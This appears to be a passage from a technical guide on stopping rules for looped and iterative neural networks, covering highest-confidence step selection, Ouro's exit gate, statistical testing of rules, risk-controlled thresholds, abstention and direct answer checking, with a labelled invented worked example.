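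This method chooses one step for a whole test set, so it is a version of the fixed step and doesn't adapt to each problem. Its advantage is that it works when conditions change. Tran and colleagues trained on ordinary images with a little noise and tested on 15 kinds of heavy corruption, such as blur and fog. Choosing the step using labelled clean images might have given the wrong step for the corrupted ones.

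| Network | Way of choosing | Average step | Accuracy | Accuracy at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-GRU | ACT, strong penalty | 3.0 | 49.9% | – |
| Conv-GRU | ACT, weak penalty | 17.8 | 50.6% | – |
| Conv-GRU | rotation | 19.6 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Conv-LiGRU | ACT, weak penalty | 2.0 | 50.4% | – |
| Conv-LiGRU | rotation | 23.6 | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Recall network | rotation | 21.0 | 42.8% | 44.4% |

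Conv-GRU and Conv-LiGRU use trained gates to control how much of the state each step replaces. The rotation method comes within 0.4 to 1.7 points of the best fixed step for each kind of corruption. It beats ACT by one to two points on average, but with Conv-LiGRU it did better than ACT on only nine of the 15 kinds. Tran and colleagues did not compare the rotation method with choosing by confidence.

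The method depends on the two tasks getting harder together. In one example, the network correctly classified a noisy picture as a cat with steadily rising confidence, but gave the wrong rotation. The rotation task would probably be useless for mazes, because a rotated maze is just another maze. Someone would have to find a different second task.

Tran and colleagues also found a problem with rules that wait until the state stops changing. In Conv-GRU, the state almost stopped changing after about 20 steps, but the loss on corrupted images kept rising.

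### What Ouro's released code does

Ouro's released code always runs every loop, so it does not achieve the savings reported for its gate. The code applies the gate to each token separately. When the user sets an exit threshold, it finds the first loop where the cumulative probability reaches that threshold and applies the readout to that loop's state, as Pagadala describes. With the default setting of q = 1, the output always comes from the last loop.

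Pagadala's own tests read the gate once per question, at the last token of the prompt, and count the later loops as saved. The SanSi simulation also makes one decision per question. The average of 4.5 loops therefore does not measure the released code, which can choose a different loop for every token and saves no loops.

Stopping separately for each token is hard because a language model looks up stored information about earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and this information differs from loop to loop. If an earlier token stopped at loop 2, later tokens have nothing to look up for it at loops 3 and 4.

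*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) ran Ouro's loops with new code to test ways of filling this gap. In the 1.4-billion-weight model with a very low exit threshold, copying a token's final state into all the later layers raised the loss by 1.56 bits per byte of text, enough to make the model useless. Reusing the information stored at the loop where the token stopped raised the loss by only 0.08 bits per byte.

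On the released code, then, the gate rule saves no loops compared with the highest-confidence rule, only the extra readouts.

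## Testing the rule on a model before relying on it

Few published experiments test the highest-confidence rule directly, and results on one network say little about another. Anyone who wants to use the rule on a particular model can test it first. The test needs problems with known answers but no further training:

1. Set aside two sets of labelled problems that the network did not train on, a selection set and a test set.
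2. Run the network for T steps on every problem, and store the answer and the confidence at each step.
3. Use the selection set to find the best fixed step and to settle any other choices, such as T or the way of averaging confidence.
4. On the test set, score the last step, the fixed step from the selection set, the highest-confidence rule and the oracle (a right answer at any step).
5. On the mixed problems, where some steps are right and others wrong, measure how often confidence ranks a right step above a wrong one.
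6. Repeat the comparison at each level of difficulty, and for runs longer than those used in training.

Storing all the probabilities is better than storing only the top answer, because the user can then try other scores and stopping rules without running the network again. For 1,000 mazes of 1,024 pixels and 50 steps, this takes about 51 million numbers, or 205 megabytes.

Pagadala checked whether stored outputs give the same results as live runs. For three stopping rules on 600 questions, the stopping loop and the answer matched in all 1,800 cases, but the underlying numbers did not always match exactly. When the model ran 20 questions five times each, the results for 16 of them differed slightly between runs until Pagadala switched on deterministic arithmetic. Such differences could decide a near-tie between two steps, so it is worth running some problems twice.

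Oracle accuracy should cover exactly the steps that the rule can choose from. Kuo and colleagues computed it over loops 1 to n + 2 for problems of length n, but their learned stopping rule could choose any loop up to 30. At length 20, the rule could therefore choose loops 23 to 30, which the oracle accuracy did not cover.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the test set has 1,000 problems. The network is right at every step on 500 of them and wrong at every step on 200, which leaves 300 mixed problems.

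| Method | Problems solved | Mixed problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 700 | 200 of 300 |
| Best fixed step | 720 | 220 of 300 |
| Highest-confidence rule | 735 | 235 of 300 |
| Oracle | 800 | 300 of 300 |

Perfect selection would solve 80 more problems than the fixed step. The rule solves 15 more, or 19% of what is available.

A gain of 15 problems could be luck. McNemar's test checks this using only the problems on which the two methods differ. Suppose the rule solves 40 problems that the fixed step misses, and misses 25 that the fixed step solves. If the methods were equally good, each of these 65 problems would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

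z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) ≈ 1.86

This is below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the rule may be useful or may make no difference. If the true gain is 1.5 points and the methods differ this often, a test needs about 2,300 problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The same net gain would be convincing if the methods differed less often. With 17 problems won and 2 lost, z would be 3.4.

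The test is valid only if the user chose all the settings beforehand. Someone who tries four ways of averaging confidence and three values of T on the test set has twelve chances to get a lucky result.

### Ranking right steps above wrong ones

The measure for mixed problems is the AUROC within each problem, which pairs every right step with every wrong one. Zhou and colleagues average the AUROC over problems, so each mixed problem counts equally. Taubenfeld and colleagues first add up the pairs from all problems. In a ten-step run, a problem with five right steps (25 pairs) would then count almost three times as much as a problem with one (nine pairs). Taubenfeld and colleagues also give no credit for ties, while Zhou and colleagues count them as half. This difference matters for a network whose confidence often rounds to 1.

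A high within-problem AUROC can come from the step number alone. If later steps tend to be both more accurate and more confident, confidence will rank right steps above wrong ones even if it contains no other useful information. One can check for this by computing the AUROC again with the step number in place of the confidence. If the two values are about equal, reporting the last step will probably work as well as the rule.

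It also helps to compare the network's confidence with the share of steps that give the same answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) made a similar comparison using language models that answered each question ten times. A trained probe ranked right responses above wrong ones much more often than chance, but the frequency of each answer did about as well. Choosing the response with the highest probe score therefore barely differed from taking a majority vote.

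### Harder problems and longer runs

An average over all problems can hide opposite effects. Suppose that the 1,000 problems in the worked example are 600 small mazes and 400 large ones:

| Mazes | Fixed step | Rule | Oracle | Won by rule | Lost by rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 small | 540 | 534 | 552 | 6 | 12 | −1.41 |
| 400 large | 180 | 201 | 248 | 34 | 13 | 3.06 |

The rule helps on large mazes and may do slight harm on small ones. Testing two groups gives two chances of a false positive, so each z should exceed 2.24 instead of 1.96. The result for large mazes still does. Since the user can see a maze's size, they could use the fixed step for small mazes and the rule for large ones, after checking this choice on new problems.

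Le and colleagues recommend testing stopping rules on problems of varying difficulty without recalibrating them. This rule should be tested the same way, with the fixed step, T and any temperatures kept as they were on the selection set, because a user who later meets harder problems will usually have no labels to refit these values.

For longer runs, it helps to plot the accuracy of the rule and of the last step at every T, up to at least twice the number of steps used in training, and to count how many answers each step corrects and how many it makes wrong. If the rule's accuracy peaks and then falls on the selection set, the run should end near the peak.

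The results apply only to the network tested, so a retrained network needs a new test even if the training recipe is unchanged. Kuo and colleagues trained 18 networks in the same way, apart from random differences, to list the distinct symbols in a sequence. On sequences longer than those in training, the networks that always used 20 loops averaged 66.1% oracle accuracy, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between networks.

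### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all choices fall on the last step | Confidence rises with each step, whether the answer is right or wrong | Report the last step, or fit a temperature for each step |
| Nearly all choices fall on the first steps | The early readouts are overconfident, or the average is mostly background | Train the early steps, or average only over the positions that matter |
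| The oracle is barely above the last step | The network rarely loses a right answer | Report the last step and work on the network instead |
| The oracle is far above the rule | Confidence ranks the steps badly, or many right answers are lucky guesses | Compare the oracle with guessing, then try a trained correctness head |
| AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within problems | Confidence reflects how hard a problem is | Use confidence to decide which problems to answer, not which step to report |
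| The rule gets worse as T grows | Later wrong answers are more confident than earlier right ones | Lower T, or train the network to keep its answers |
| Many steps tie at a confidence of 1 | Rounding | Compare the total probability of the other options |
| Reported answers are less accurate than their confidence suggests | The highest of several noisy values tends to be too high | Recalibrate using only the reported answers |
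| The gain disappears on the test set | The user tried too many settings, or the two sets differ | Try fewer settings on more problems |

### How the choice of threshold can decide a comparison

A test must also set up the rival rules fairly, and Pagadala's experiments show how much this can matter. They compared two signals for stopping the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro model, whose weights stayed frozen. One was Ouro's own exit gate, and the other was a small trained probe that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same at all later loops. The probe's inputs include the top probability, the entropy and the gate's output.

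Each signal needs a threshold and a maximum number of loops. Pagadala chose both on 20,250 development questions, from up to 204 combinations per signal and question set. There were two ways of choosing:

- The lenient way accepted any combination that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four loops.
- The strict way also required the upper 95% limit on the loss to be at most one point. Pagadala estimated this limit by resampling the questions 2,000 times.

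Both then took the acceptable combination that saved the most loops. Pagadala wrote down the plan in advance and applied the chosen settings once to a sealed test set of 8,517 questions. Of these, 4,750 came from three of the question sets used in development:

| Way of choosing | Signal | Loops saved, as a share of four | Loss on OpenBookQA | Loss on CommonsenseQA | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
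| Lenient | probe | 0.337 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Lenient | gate | 0.359 | 1.57 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Strict | probe | 0.239 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Strict | gate | 0.186 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

With the strict choice, the probe saved a larger fraction of the loops than the gate, by 0.053 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.057). With the lenient choice, it saved a smaller fraction, by 0.022 (0.018 to 0.026). A researcher who tried only one way of choosing would have reported a clear winner, but which method won would have depended on the choice.

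Neither result shows which signal is better at equal accuracy. Five of the six lenient settings lost more than the permitted one point of accuracy on the test set. Under the strict choice, the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate lost 0.08, so part of the probe's extra saving came from giving up more accuracy. Most of the probe's lead also came from one question set, CommonsenseQA.

Pagadala offers a partial explanation for the reversal. The upper limit on the loss widens whenever an answer changes between right and wrong, even if gains and losses cancel out. On development data, with 20% of loops saved, the probe caused 1.3 such changes per 100 questions and the gate caused 3.3, so the strict choice penalised the gate more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a stopping rule based on the KL divergence between successive loops changed even more answers than the gate and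 still did well under the strict choice.

That KL rule needs no training, and it saved 23.8% of the loops, almost exactly as much as the probe. A threshold on the top probability saved only 17.1%, which is further evidence that confidence is a weak stopping signal on Ouro. Pagadala did not test the highest-confidence rule.

The other 3,767 test questions came from two sets not used in development. Here each signal used one setting for both sets. On Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations, the probe stopped at the second loop on 1,785 of 1,930 questions. It saved almost half the loops, but accuracy fell by 3.26 points, from 43.3% to 40.1%. The gate lost no accuracy there but saved less than 3% of the loops. On PIQA, which covers physical common sense, the probe lost 0.71 points, which was within the limit.

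The test set was also too small to prove some of the losses acceptable. If stopping early truly costs nothing but changes whether the answer is right on a share s of n questions, the expected upper limit on the loss is about

1.645 × √(s / n)

For HellaSwag's 750 questions and s = 5%, that is 1.34 points. Showing that the loss is below one point would take about 1,350 questions, even for a rule that loses nothing.

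### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Pagadala's strict choice gives no formal guarantee. It tries many combinations on the same questions, so some can pass by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that allows for this:

1. List the candidate thresholds and decide on a tolerable risk α, such as a 10% chance of losing a right answer by stopping early.
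2. For each candidate, calculate how likely a result at least this good would be on the calibration problems if the true risk were above α. This is its p-value.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of candidates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true risk of at most α. The user chooses δ, typically 10%.

Suppose there are 400 calibration problems and ten thresholds, with α and δ both at 10%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by ten, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 1%. This means it can lose at most 26 right answers, or 6.5%, on the calibration problems. A user who accepted an observed loss of 10% would have no margin for sampling error.

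Fixed-sequence testing is less demanding. The user tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. No correction is needed, so in this example a threshold can lose up to 31 right answers and still pass.

The method works for any setting, not only thresholds. Someone using the highest-confidence rule could list several values of T and keep those with an acceptable error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) has instructions for applying the method.

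*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans et al., 2024) adapts risk control to networks that can stop early. It measures how much worse the early answer is than the last one. Stopping early counts as +1 if it loses a right answer and −1 if it keeps a right answer that the network would later have changed to a wrong one. The average must stay below a tolerance ε. Without labels, the last answer can be used in place of the correct one, but the guarantee then covers only agreement with the last answer.

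They offer two levels of guarantee. The weaker one holds on average over possible calibration sets and requires

n / (n + 1) × (average loss on n calibration problems) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 problems and a tolerance of 5%, the average loss on those problems can be at most 4.05%. The stronger guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for the user's particular calibration set. To get it, the user starts at the highest threshold and lowers it for as long as an upper limit on the risk stays below the tolerance.

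Four image classifiers ran about 61% fewer layers on ImageNet under the weaker guarantee and 46% fewer under the stronger one, with only 100 calibration images and a tolerance of five points. Jazbec and colleagues also repeated earlier language experiments that had used Learn then Test, and their method saved more computation than Learn then Test under the same guarantee. They recommend their method unless accuracy is known to fall as the network goes deeper.

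That exception matters for iterative networks, which can lose accuracy as they run. If one does, the user can apply Learn then Test, which does not require accuracy to rise, or stop the run before accuracy starts to fall.

Both methods assume that calibration and test problems are independent draws from the same source, so calibrating on small mazes guarantees nothing about large ones. The Social IQa result shows how badly a setting can transfer to unfamiliar questions, although the threshold used there had no formal guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is for the average over all problems, so results can be much worse on one type of problem than on the rest.

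Limiting the loss from early stopping also does little to ensure that the answers are right. If the last step is right on 60% of problems, a rule with a five-point tolerance can be wrong on 45% of them and still meet its guarantee.

### Declining to answer

When no step deserves trust, the program can abstain. After the highest-confidence rule has chosen an answer, the program reports it only if its confidence reaches a cutoff. The table continues the worked example, again with invented numbers:

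| Minimum confidence | Problems answered | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 735 | 26.5% |
| 0.80 | 760 | 646 | 15.0% |
| 0.90 | 520 | 484 | 6.9% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 291 | 3.0% |

Learn then Test can choose the cutoff so that the error rate among answered problems stays below a limit. For a limit of 10%, the cutoff of 0.90 has a p-value of about 0.009. With δ at 5% and three cutoffs to test, the p-value has to be below 0.017, so 0.90 passes.

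Because the method counts actual errors, the confidences only have to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. They do not have to be accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty scores were better for comparing different questions than for comparing responses to the same question, so confidence may be good enough for deciding when to abstain even if it is useless for choosing a step.

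Abstaining can also save computation on problems the network will never solve, which Kubaty and colleagues call futile. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds for language models that write out their reasoning. The model answers when its confidence reaches the upper threshold and gives up when its confidence is below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the reasoning gets longer, because a constant one would stop the model only if its confidence fell.

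A model that gives up may miss a right answer. Wang and colleagues measure this loss as the share of outputs, from the step where the model gives up to the end of the budget, that would have been right. If a model gives up at step 3 of 10, and four of the eight outputs from step 3 onwards would have been right, the loss is 0.5. They set both thresholds with risk control on labelled problems.

The program has to check answers directly to catch cases where the network settles on a wrong answer with growing confidence. Neither a cutoff nor a lower threshold will catch these errors.

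### Checking the answer directly

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku is right if it keeps the given digits and each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A maze path is valid if it connects the start to the end without crossing a wall.

With such a check, the program can report the first output that passes, whatever its confidence. This reaches the oracle accuracy, so in the worked example the program would solve 800 problems instead of 735. It would also identify the 200 unsolved problems and could stop each run at the first valid answer. If a problem has several solutions, the check accepts any of them.

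Checking an output is not always worthwhile. To confirm that a path through a maze is the shortest, a program has to find the length of the shortest path, and an ordinary search that does so also solves the maze. For prefix sums, computing the right output takes no more work than checking it. These tasks are useful for studying iterative networks, but ordinary programs can solve them without a network.

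For most questions for a language model, and for the best move in chess, no check is both fast and complete. A partial check can still help. For example, a chess program can discard every step whose output is an illegal move, then apply the highest-confidence rule to the remaining steps.
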